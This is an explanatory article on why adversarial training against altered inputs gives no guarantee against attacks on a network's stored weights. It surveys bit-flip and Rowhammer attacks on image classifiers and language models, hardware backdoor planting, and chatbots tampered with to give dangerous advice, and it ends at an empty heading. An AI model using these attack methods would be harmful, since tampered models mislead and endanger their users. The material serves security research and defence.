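# Why adversarial training does not protect neural networks against attacks on their parameters

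## Neural networks, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training trains neural networks to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters their inputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets those numbers. Adversarial training grew out of work on image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make an otherwise accurate network misread it. An attacker who can reach the stored weights can change the network instead of the picture. Adversarial training was not designed for such attacks, and whether it helps against them depends on what it does to a network.

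### What a classifier computes

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as an image given as a list of pixel values, and θ (theta) is the list of all its weights. It outputs one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so the answer is wrong when the margin is negative.

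The computation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses a small network that takes 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its layers have 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, and the last ten give the scores for the digits 0 to 9. With one weight for every connection, the network has about 111,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

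Training starts from random weights θ and a set of examples with known labels. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. For each small batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After training, θ stays fixed while people use the network on different inputs x.

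### Adversarial examples and the budget that bounds them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would change a classifier's answer, and for every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the change averaged about 0.0065 over 64 images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on different data.

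These changes were effective because they were deliberately chosen. In the same paper's MNIST experiments, chosen changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise roughly sixteen times larger left about half the digits correctly classified.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation of adversarial examples based on the arithmetic of a single layer. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average size of m. If every input shifts by a small amount ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, the sum moves by ε·m·n. Each shift is too small to see, but the effects add up when n is large. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 1/255 per input, the sum moves by almost 6.

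The problem only makes sense if the change is limited, since otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. This limit is called the perturbation budget. The most common budget caps the size of the change to each pixel value at ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ (delta) is the list of changes. Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most eight levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended networks, fixed the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers pick these values so that the true label of the picture stays the same. The leaderboard also assumes that the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights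 θ, but cannot change them.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues tried to make a network resist adversarial examples by training it on them alongside ordinary images. On MNIST, its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes had little effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants.

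The formulation that later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Their version looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

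The maximum inside the brackets represents an attacker searching for the most damaging allowed change to one input, and the minimum outside represents the trainer searching for weights for which even that change does little harm. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no allowed change to that input can produce a wrong answer. This guarantee makes the formulation attractive, but it covers only input changes δ within the budget. It does not cover an attacker changing the weights θ, because the formula assumes that only the trainer changes them.

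In each training step, the program takes a batch of labelled images and, with the weights held fixed, runs a short search on each image for the change within the budget that raises the loss the most. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this search took seven small steps from a random starting point. The program then replaces the original images with the altered ones, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights as in ordinary training. The next batch needs fresh alterations because the weights have changed, and the old alterations may no longer be the ones that raise the loss the most.

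The search finds a bad change, though not provably the worst one, so in practice the guarantee is approximate. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that it reached similar losses, with no extreme outliers, which is evidence that the approximation is good. They also found that resisting altered inputs takes a larger network than classifying clean ones. Very small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class.

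Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a widely used variant called TRADES. Its loss has one term for accuracy on the unaltered image and a second term, weighted by an adjustable factor, that compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the unaltered image instead of with the correct label. This second term measures the largest gap between the two outputs that an alteration within the budget can produce.

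### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and current results

Researchers evaluate a defended network by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated input-level attack. Checking every possible change within the budget is computationally infeasible for networks of any useful size, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so that figures from different laboratories are comparable.

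Adversarial training makes networks much more robust to adversarial examples than ordinary training does. Mądry and colleagues report that an ordinary MNIST network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack, while their adversarially trained one kept 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran with the same perturbation limit. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did less well, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, while ordinary training of the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Raising robust accuracy also tends to lower clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the robustness term in TRADES on a CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

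For current figures, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the RobustBench entries with ordinary networks. The most robust entry for each dataset stands as follows.

| Dataset | Budget per pixel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

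All three entries add a further processing step after adversarial training, so adversarial training alone does not account for the whole figure. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and better ones may exist outside it. A network that withstands the standard attacks on three out of four CIFAR-10 images is a real achievement by the standards of 2017, but it is still far from immune, even on small images and against one narrow kind of change.

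### How computers store weights, and how weights change

Each of those accuracy figures applies to a network running with the weights that training produced. The weights are stored as bits in a file or a memory chip, and the encoding determines how much one wrong bit can change a weight.

Training normally uses floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and 23 for the digits. Some bits affect the value far more than others. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸.

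To save memory and time, many deployed networks instead use quantised weights, which are small whole numbers, often of 8 bits, that share a scale factor. With a scale of 0.005, for example, a weight of 0.1 becomes the integer 20, and the available values run from −0.64 to 0.635. Rounding to the nearest step moves a weight by at most 0.0025. A bit flip cannot make a quantised weight extremely large, but it can shift it by 128 steps, about half the range, which would turn 0.1 into −0.54.

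A network's weights can change after training in several ways. Hardware faults can change bits at random, for instance when a particle strikes a memory cell or a chip ages. Attackers can also cause memory errors on purpose, and Tsai and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks that physically flip bits in the memory holding a network's weights. Someone who can write to a model file, or who distributes a doctored copy, can edit any of the weights. Owners routinely train a network further to adapt it to a new task, which tends to change a great many weights slightly. Quantisation also changes weights, but the owner does it knowingly and can test the result before release.

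These cases call for different budgets. For memory errors the natural limit is the number of bits changed, for an edited file it may be a maximum change per weight, and for further training it may be the amount of data or computing time. Two experiments on "weight changes" can therefore involve very different changes.

### Three readings of the claim

"Adversarial training fails against parameter attacks" can express three different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

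The claim that adversarial training does not protect a network's parameters can mean that training on altered inputs gives the network no extra weight robustness, which is the ability to keep its accuracy when its weights change within a stated budget. To test this, researchers can apply the same budget of weight changes to an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one, then measure how much accuracy each loses. A stronger claim is that adversarial training reduces weight robustness. Tsai and colleagues report this for their MNIST network, which is a small network on an easy dataset.

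The sentence can also mean that weight changes can remove the input robustness that adversarial training gave. Testing this claim means comparing the same network's robust accuracy before and after the change, so no ordinary network is needed. Clean accuracy might hardly change. The claim could be true even if adversarially trained networks kept their clean accuracy better than ordinary ones when their weights change.

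Finally, people sometimes mean that a network remains unprotected even when it is trained against worst-case changes to its weights θ instead of its input x. This claim is about a different training method, and it is the most disputable of the three. Tsai and colleagues call such training "not meaningful" because the minimum and the maximum would then both be taken over the weights. Yet in their own experiment, a network trained with a penalty on sensitivity to small changes did resist changes to its weights. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) altered inputs and weights together during training to improve input robustness. Small weight changes improved it but large ones reduced it, so they concluded that input and weight robustness are "not mutually beneficial".

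## How an attack on parameters differs from an attack on inputs

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For a classifier f(x; θ), an input-level attacker chooses the input x without changing the weights θ, whereas a parameter-level attacker changes θ while the network's ordinary users supply x. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) note in *DeepHammer* that an adversarial example makes the network misclassify one specially prepared input, while their attack lowers its accuracy on legitimate inputs.

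| | Input-level attack | Parameter-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input x | The stored weights θ |
| Access needed | Permission to submit inputs | A way to alter the memory or file that holds the weights |
| Timing | At each query | Once, at any time after training |
| Inputs affected | Usually one per alteration | Potentially every later input |
| Usual budget | Maximum change per pixel value | Number of bits changed |
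| Possible traces | Odd inputs in the logs | Altered weights, memory errors, crashes, worse answers to ordinary inputs |

An attacker who changes inputs needs much less access than one who changes parameters. Anyone who can upload a picture to an image classifier can try an adversarial example, but they have to prepare a new one for each picture. An attacker who targets the parameters must first gain access to the weights, but a single successful change then affects everyone who uses the network.

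In Yao and colleagues' setting, the attacker runs a program without administrator rights on the same computer as the network, as can happen when cloud customers share a machine. The program can read the file of weights but cannot write to it, so it alters the copy in working memory by exploiting Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to some cells can flip bits in neighbouring ones. The file on disk stays intact, and the flipped bits generally disappear when the machine restarts. An attacker who can edit the model file makes a lasting change and needs no hardware weakness.

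### The arithmetic of one stored weight

Computers usually store signed whole numbers in a format called two's complement, in which the top bit counts as negative. An 8-bit weight with bits b₇ to b₀ has the value

−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

In 8-bit two's complement, a weight of 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000010, which is 2. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. Both changes count equally against a limit on the number of flipped bits, but the second moves the weight 128 times as far.

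*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) stores weights in this format and scales each layer so that its largest weight becomes 127. One step is then the largest weight divided by 127, so flipping the top bit changes any weight in that layer by slightly more than the largest weight. A weight near zero, which had contributed almost nothing to the output, becomes one of the largest in the layer.

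The pixel budgets used in adversarial training allow many small changes, while a budget of flipped bits allows a few large ones. A budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture move by about 3% of their range. With a budget of one bit, an attacker can change only a single weight, but by up to half its range. The number of changed bits is also a poor guide to the size of a change. Brightening a pixel from 127 to 128 changes its value by one level out of 256 but flips all eight bits, from 01111111 to 10000000.

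Rakin and colleagues state the attacker's problem in a form that resembles the inner maximum of adversarial training:

maximise over θ̂: L(θ̂, x, y) − L(θ, x, y), where θ̂ and θ differ in at most N bits

Here θ̂ is the altered set of weights, and y is the answer the undamaged network gave. The loss has the same role in both problems, but the attacker now searches over weights, and N limits how many bits the attacker can change.

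### Thirteen chosen bits and a hundred random ones

Rakin and colleagues tested their attack on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, after converting its weights to 8 bits. The conversion lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 69.5%. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million then lowered it to 0.1%. When they instead flipped 100 bits at random in the same network, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

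They attacked three other ImageNet classifiers in the same way. Each row gives the median number of flips, over five trials, that took accuracy below 0.2%.

| Network | Stored bits | Accuracy with 8-bit weights | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

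Larger ResNets did not need more flips to fail than smaller ones. Storing weights in fewer bits did not help either. On CIFAR-10, networks with 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit weights mostly failed after fewer than 20 flips, with no clear trend across bit widths. Rakin and colleagues also trained a network against such flips, but this did not make it more robust.

Weight changes chosen by an attacker do more damage than random ones, and Szegedy and colleagues found a similar gap for changes to images. A network can therefore tolerate random faults well and still have very little robustness against an attack on its weights. Its tolerance of random faults also depends on the number format. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked weight was enough to make a floating-point ResNet-18 useless. They chose to study quantised networks because these are harder to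 break.

A few weights can matter so much because the network uses them for every input, and an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones. In VGG-16, another image classifier, 20 flips in the first layer reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10.06%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.61%. Rakin and colleagues connect this to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, in which many small effects add up, but warn that it may be too simple for other network designs. In ResNets, for example, the damaging flips were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

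### Why accuracy stops at chance

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give an accuracy of 0.1%. Input-level attacks can reach 0%. Rakin and colleagues explain that an input-level attacker alters each picture separately, and so can make the network misclassify every one. A parameter-level attacker has to make a single altered network misclassify all the pictures.

Yao and colleagues observed that such a network puts nearly every input into the same class rather than guessing at random. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, 18 flips made a small ResNet assign 99.63% of the test pictures to a single class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a network that always gives the same answer is right 10% of the time. To score well below that, a damaged network would have to keep telling the classes apart but label them wrongly, which would require most of its ability to recognise pictures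 to survive the attack.

A parameter-level attack can push accuracy below chance level, though. Two speech-recognition networks in Yao and colleagues' experiments fell to 3.4% and 3.3%, although random guessing among their twelve classes would give 8.3%. An uneven test set could explain this, since a network that always gives the same answer is right only as often as that answer occurs. An accuracy of 0% under an input-level attack and 10% under a parameter-level attack can both mean that the network has become useless, so the two figures do not show which attack is stronger.

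### One flip in a language model

Flipping a single bit can disable a large language model, even though these models have far more weights than image classifiers. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With weights stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers, flipping one chosen bit reduced every model's accuracy to 0%. The largest, Qwen3-14B, stores its weights in about 237 billion bits, and its accuracy fell from 77%.

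Each of the seven models had between 8 and 53 bits, any one of which could take MMLU accuracy below chance when flipped. Qwen3-14B had 40 of these bits and the smaller Qwen3-4B had 15, so size gave no protection here. When Guo and colleagues excluded the part of Llama-3.1-8B that held most of its critical bits, they still found 18 elsewhere.

Quantisation helped a little. When the attacker could change only the 8-bit weights, flipping a single bit took accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. But quantised language models also keep some numbers in floating point, and when the attacker could change those too, a single flip succeeded in all 14.

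The damaged language model scored 0% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%, because Guo and colleagues counted an answer only if the model's output matched the reference exactly. A classifier always outputs one of its classes, but a damaged language model can produce text that contains no valid option.

These are software experiments in which the attacker knows all the weights. Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs and measured accuracy on only 100 examples, but a fall from 77% to 0% is far too large to be an accident of a small sample. Flips selected on MMLU also reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to 0% on a set of school mathematics problems. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 79% to 32% for Llama and from 83% to 41% for Qwen.

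Guo and colleagues reduced a 1.8-billion-parameter model to 0% accuracy with one bit flip, on a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In earlier work they cite, the same model still had 94% accuracy after 500 flips, all limited to the sign bits of the weights, because that attack was weak.

### What the attacker has to know

Rakin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and all its weights, and who has a small sample of suitable inputs. The attacker does not need the training data or the training settings. RobustBench also assumes full knowledge of the weights. The assumption is reasonable for the many services that run publicly released networks, as Yao and colleagues note. For private networks, they point to research on recovering weights through leaks such as a chip's power use, which is harder.

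*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, November 2026) drops most of this assumption. It presents CoarseHammer, an attack that uses no weights, gradients or test data. The attacker still has to know the architecture, which other researchers have recovered from running systems.

The attack is possible because quantised networks keep a small number of values at higher precision for numerical stability, and most of the vulnerability is in those values. In ResNet-18, one random flip among the high-precision values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one among the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero. The 8-bit weights make up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the stored bits in the six image and audio classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested, so a flip at a random position is nearly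 always harmless. The finding that 100 random flips barely matter therefore reflects an average over many robust bits and a few fragile ones.

In simulations where every attempted flip succeeds, the attack reduced those six classifiers and four language models to chance level in 81.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips. The attacker can choose bits much less precisely than in the earlier work, since any bit in the fragile group works, so the distinction between random and chosen faults is less sharp than it appears from the ResNet-18 figures.

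Keeping the weights secret while continuing to train the network also protects it less than it might seem to. An attack planned from an old copy of the weights goes out of date as the weights change, but CoarseHammer does not depend on their values. Abumandour and colleagues continued to train the six classifiers while flipping up to four bits in each pass through the data. Accuracy fell to chance level in every run on four of the classifiers. The other two, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, recovered some accuracy between flips, but still fell to chance level in 92% and 44% of runs, respectively.

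### Simulated flips and real memory

*A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) points out that most studies of bit flips change the weights in software. A simulated attacker can flip any bit, but in a real memory chip only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip.

Yao and colleagues ran their attack on a desktop computer with older DDR3 memory. They reduced the accuracy of 12 quantised networks to near or below chance with 2 to 24 bit flips each, and the final stage of the attack took minutes. ResNet-18 needed 24 flips, compared with a median of 13 when Rakin and colleagues could flip any bit. The difference roughly indicates how much the hardware limits the attacker. Additional unplanned flips made the loss of accuracy smaller, so the attack also had to be precise.

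Their memory was unusually easy to disturb, with about 600,000 weak cells. When they repeated the analysis with a thousandth of those cells, two of the four networks still fell to chance level. Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory with only 0.01 flippable bits per million. In that simulation, CoarseHammer reached chance level in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks, including those by Rakin and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues, never did. On a real server with DDR4 memory, CoarseHammer brought the median accuracy of each of the ten models to within 2.2 percentage points of chance. ResNet-50 remained furthest from chance, falling from 96.1% to 13.4%.

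Hardware causes more trouble for attacks that aim at a precise change of behaviour. A backdoor, for example, makes a network behave normally except on inputs containing a trigger chosen by the attacker. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) reports that backdoors planned without regard to the memory chip are unreliable, because unintended bit flips weaken the backdoor and reduce ordinary accuracy. When the plan took each chip's weak cells into account, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time on three DDR4 chips, and accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images stayed above 83%.

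All of these demonstrations targeted a computer's main memory, but most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. A single flip cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The classifiers used 16-bit floating-point weights, which are the easier target. The attacker had to share the card with the victim, and the card's error correction was off.

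Nvidia responded by recommending error correction, which repairs single flipped bits as the processor reads them. About a year later, researchers at the University of Toronto caused errors on the same type of card with error correction switched on, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). One day of attempts on one section of the memory produced 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it did not detect. The researchers used the weakness to take control of the host computer. An attacker with that control can rewrite weights directly instead of relying on whichever bits happen to flip.

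### An attacker without a budget

Researchers studying adversarial examples set a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, then measure how much accuracy remains. Those studying bit flips have mostly chosen a level of damage instead, usually a fall to chance-level accuracy, and counted the flips needed to cause it. Hector and colleagues complain that the maximum number of flips is "hardly ever mentioned", so the attacker can continue for as long as it takes. They consider this unrealistic because physical attacks can cause only a limited number of faults and protective systems may detect them.

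They trained five copies of each of two CIFAR-10 classifiers from different random starting points and attacked each copy five times. The table gives the range of the five copies' average flip counts.

| Accuracy falls below | Flips for ResNet-20 | Flips for VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% (near chance) | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

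The first few flips do most of the damage. For VGG-11, most of the flips go into lowering accuracy from 25% to 11%, when the network is already useless in practice. The number of flips needed for this last step also varies the most between attacks. Over five attacks on one copy of VGG-11, the standard deviation was about 4 flips at 25% accuracy and 52 at 11%. Hector and colleagues also mention two published experiments on the same VGG-11 network, which needed averages of 56.6 and 16.4 flips.

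This variation matters when comparing how robust different training methods make a network's weights. If a defended network needs 30 more flips than an undefended one to reach chance level, the difference may come from the random starting point. Hector and colleagues recommend testing several trained copies and either fixing a budget or reporting several accuracy levels.

A flip count also depends on how good the attack is. On one small network, a simple variant of the standard attack needed over 50 fewer flips to reduce accuracy to 20%. Published counts are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs.

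### What a defender could notice

An adversarial example enters the network as an input, so the operator can log it and inspect it later, although the alteration may be too small to see. The network itself is unchanged. After an attack on the parameters, the inputs are normal, and the evidence is in the weights, the hardware or the outputs.

A few test questions with known answers would expose an attack that reduces accuracy to chance level. The attack may be harder to detect by inspecting the weights. Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept the changed weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer, so a search for extreme values would miss them. An operator who compares the weights with a trusted copy while the network is running would find any change.

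Failed attempts can also leave traces. In the University of Toronto experiments, about once every two hours the card detected an error it could not repair and stopped all work until someone reset it. The Hacker News reports that the researchers advise operators to watch the card's error counters and avoid sharing cards between customers. CoarseHammer crashed the program under attack in fewer than 3% of runs on the image and audio classifiers, and never on the language models.

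The hardest attacks to notice leave most answers intact. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the security company Eclypsium demonstrated two such attacks on chatbots in October 2026. Its researchers remotely altered one model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. Nvidia, whose hardware Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks them.

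## Why robustness to changed inputs does not imply robustness to changed weights

Adversarial training holds a network's weights fixed while it searches for harmful inputs, so it gives no guarantee against changes to the weights. The network could still resist such changes in practice, for reasons its trainers did not plan.

### The argument step by step

The argument rests on three premises.

1. The search for the worst case covers inputs only. The inner maximum of the min-max formula ranges over input changes δ, while θ stays the same.
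2. Robust accuracy describes only f(·; θ), the function that one particular set of weights defines.
3. An attacker who replaces θ with θ′ replaces the function. The trainer did not choose f(·; θ′) for its low worst-case loss, and nobody measured its robust accuracy.

Even if f(x + δ; θ) is correct for every allowed input change δ, f(x; θ′) can be wrong when the weights change from θ to θ′. For example, a network may classify every slightly altered version of a picture correctly but misclassify the original once someone changes a weight. Training passes through many other sets of weights before reaching θ, but each step aims only to lower the loss at the next set. Training does not require the loss to be low at all weights near θ.

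Adversarial training also searches for the worst change to each example separately. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) points out that this ignores the overall effect on many examples. A weight change affects all examples at once, and the inner maximum does not capture that kind of harm.

The premises do not show that weight robustness must be low, because they give no reason why f(·; θ′) would perform badly. Networks can be robust in ways that nobody trained them to be. For example, ordinary training does not prepare a network for memory faults, yet Rakin and colleagues' quantised ResNet-18 tolerated random bit flips well. Only measurement can therefore settle whether adversarial training adds weight robustness.

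### A classifier with four weights

A small linear classifier shows how changes to inputs differ from changes to weights. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to get a score, then outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. For the input x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and the weights w = (0.5, 0.25, −0.25, 0.1), the score is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the output is A.

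An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 does the most harm by lowering the three inputs with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight. The score then falls by 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1) = 0.22, to 0.38, and the answer is still A. An attacker who can change each weight by up to 0.2 does the most harm by lowering all four. The score falls by 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.8, to −0.2, and the answer becomes B.

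In general, for a limit of ε on each change:

largest fall from changed inputs = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + |w₄|)

largest fall from changed weights = ε · (|x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| + |x₄|)

Training sets the weights, so it can reduce the sum that determines how much input changes move the score. It can't affect the corresponding sum for weight changes, because that sum depends on the inputs people supply. Adversarial training could therefore protect this classifier's weights only by raising the score.

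Halving all the weights halves every score but changes no answer on any input, so the classifier stays exactly as robust to changed inputs. A weight change of a given size now does more relative harm, however, because each score is closer to the point where the answer changes.

| | Original weights | Halved weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lowest score, inputs changed by up to 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
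| Lowest score, weights changed by up to 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Lowest score, weights changed by up to 40% of the largest weight | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Changing each weight by 0.15 is enough to bring the original score to zero, and 0.075 is enough for the halved one. Halving the weights no longer makes the attack easier when the budget is a fraction of the largest weight, as in the last row. The budget is then 0.2 for the original weights and 0.1 for the halved ones, and every number for the halved classifier is half the original. The weight attacker still changes the answer in both cases.

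### Identical functions with different weight robustness

A network with several layers can produce exactly the same scores with weights of different sizes. ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero, doubles its output when its input doubles, so doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the final scores unchanged. *Minimum sharpness* (Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi, 2021) describes the general case, in which each layer's weights are scaled by their own positive factor and the factors multiply to 1. The network still computes the same function, but its sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves as the weights change, can vary without limit.

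Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same robust accuracy, even if one has a layer with much smaller weights. That layer is much easier to disrupt if an attacker can change each weight by a fixed amount. Robustness to changed inputs therefore does not determine robustness to changed weights when the limit on each weight's change is fixed.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, use a budget that grows and shrinks with the weights. If θ⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of weights in layer l and ν⁽ˡ⁾ the list of changes to them, they require

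‖ν⁽ˡ⁾‖₂ ≤ ξ · ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖₂ for every layer l

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of squares) and ξ (xi) is a fixed fraction. To test this, they multiplied the main layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 0.5 and by 2, which hardly affects its answers because later layers cancel the scaling. Their measure of the damage from chosen weight changes stayed between 6.48 and 6.50. An unscaled measure, the largest curvature of the loss, was 1,990 for the original network, 7,936 for the halved version and 505 for the doubled one.

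The 8-bit format that Rakin and colleagues attacked has a similar scaling built in, so halving a layer's weights changes only its scale factor, not the stored integers. A bit flip then does the same relative harm as before.

Weight robustness does not depend only on the function a network computes, even when the budget for weight changes is a fixed fraction of the weights' length. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, adds the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class. This shifts all the scores for a given input by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the weights can become arbitrarily large. The budget grows with them and eventually allows changes large enough to ruin the network.

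### A bound for deeper networks

Tsai and colleagues carry the arithmetic of the linear example through a network with L layers. They suppose that an attacker can change every input value by up to ε_x and every weight in layer N by up to ε_N. If N is not the last layer, the score of the correct class y, minus that of a rival class r, falls by at most

C · [ ε_N · ‖z^(N−1)‖₁ + ε_x · B · (‖W^N‖∞ + d_N · ε_N) ]

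where

B = ‖W^1‖∞ · … · ‖W^(N−1)‖∞

C = ‖W^(N+1)‖∞ · … · ‖W^(L−1)‖∞ · ‖W^L_y − W^L_r‖₁

W^k stands for the weights of layer k, and W^L_y for the last-layer weights that produce the score of class y. The activations that enter layer N are z^(N−1), and d_N is how many there are. ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For a layer, ‖W‖∞ is the largest such sum over the weights of any one unit, which limits how much the layer can magnify a change.

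The term ε_N · ‖z^(N−1)‖₁ gives the error from changed weights. It has the same form as 0.2 × 4 in the linear example, with activations in place of inputs. The error from changed inputs is ε_x · B · ‖W^N‖∞, because an input change passes through the earlier layers, each of which can magnify it. Both errors then pass through the later layers, so C multiplies every term. The remaining term contains both ε_x and ε_N because altered weights can also magnify an altered input.

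An attacker can change the first layer's weights, which multiply the input directly. Suppose an image has 100 white pixels with value 1 and the rest are black, with value 0. Changing every first-layer weight by 0.01 can shift each unit's sum by 1, however the network was trained. Training can only affect how much that shift matters in later layers.

Doubling layer 1's weights and halving layer 2's leaves the product of their norms unchanged, so the input term in the bound also stays the same. But the activations entering layer 2 double, so a fixed change to that layer's weights can do twice as much harm, while the same change to layer 1 can do half as much.

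The companion paper *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler last-layer bound for weight changes alone, 2 · ε_L · ‖z^(L−1)‖₁. The factor of 2 is there because the attacker can lower the correct class's weights and raise the rival class's at the same time.

An upper bound cannot prove that a network is vulnerable. This one assumes that every layer magnifies the error as much as possible, although errors often cancel and ReLU units often output zero. The answer will not change if the bound is smaller than the margin, but it may or may not change if the bound is larger. A larger weight term in an adversarially trained network would therefore not show that the network was more fragile. Tsai and colleagues base their claim of greater fragility on a separate MNIST experiment.

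### Why the two kinds of robustness could rise together

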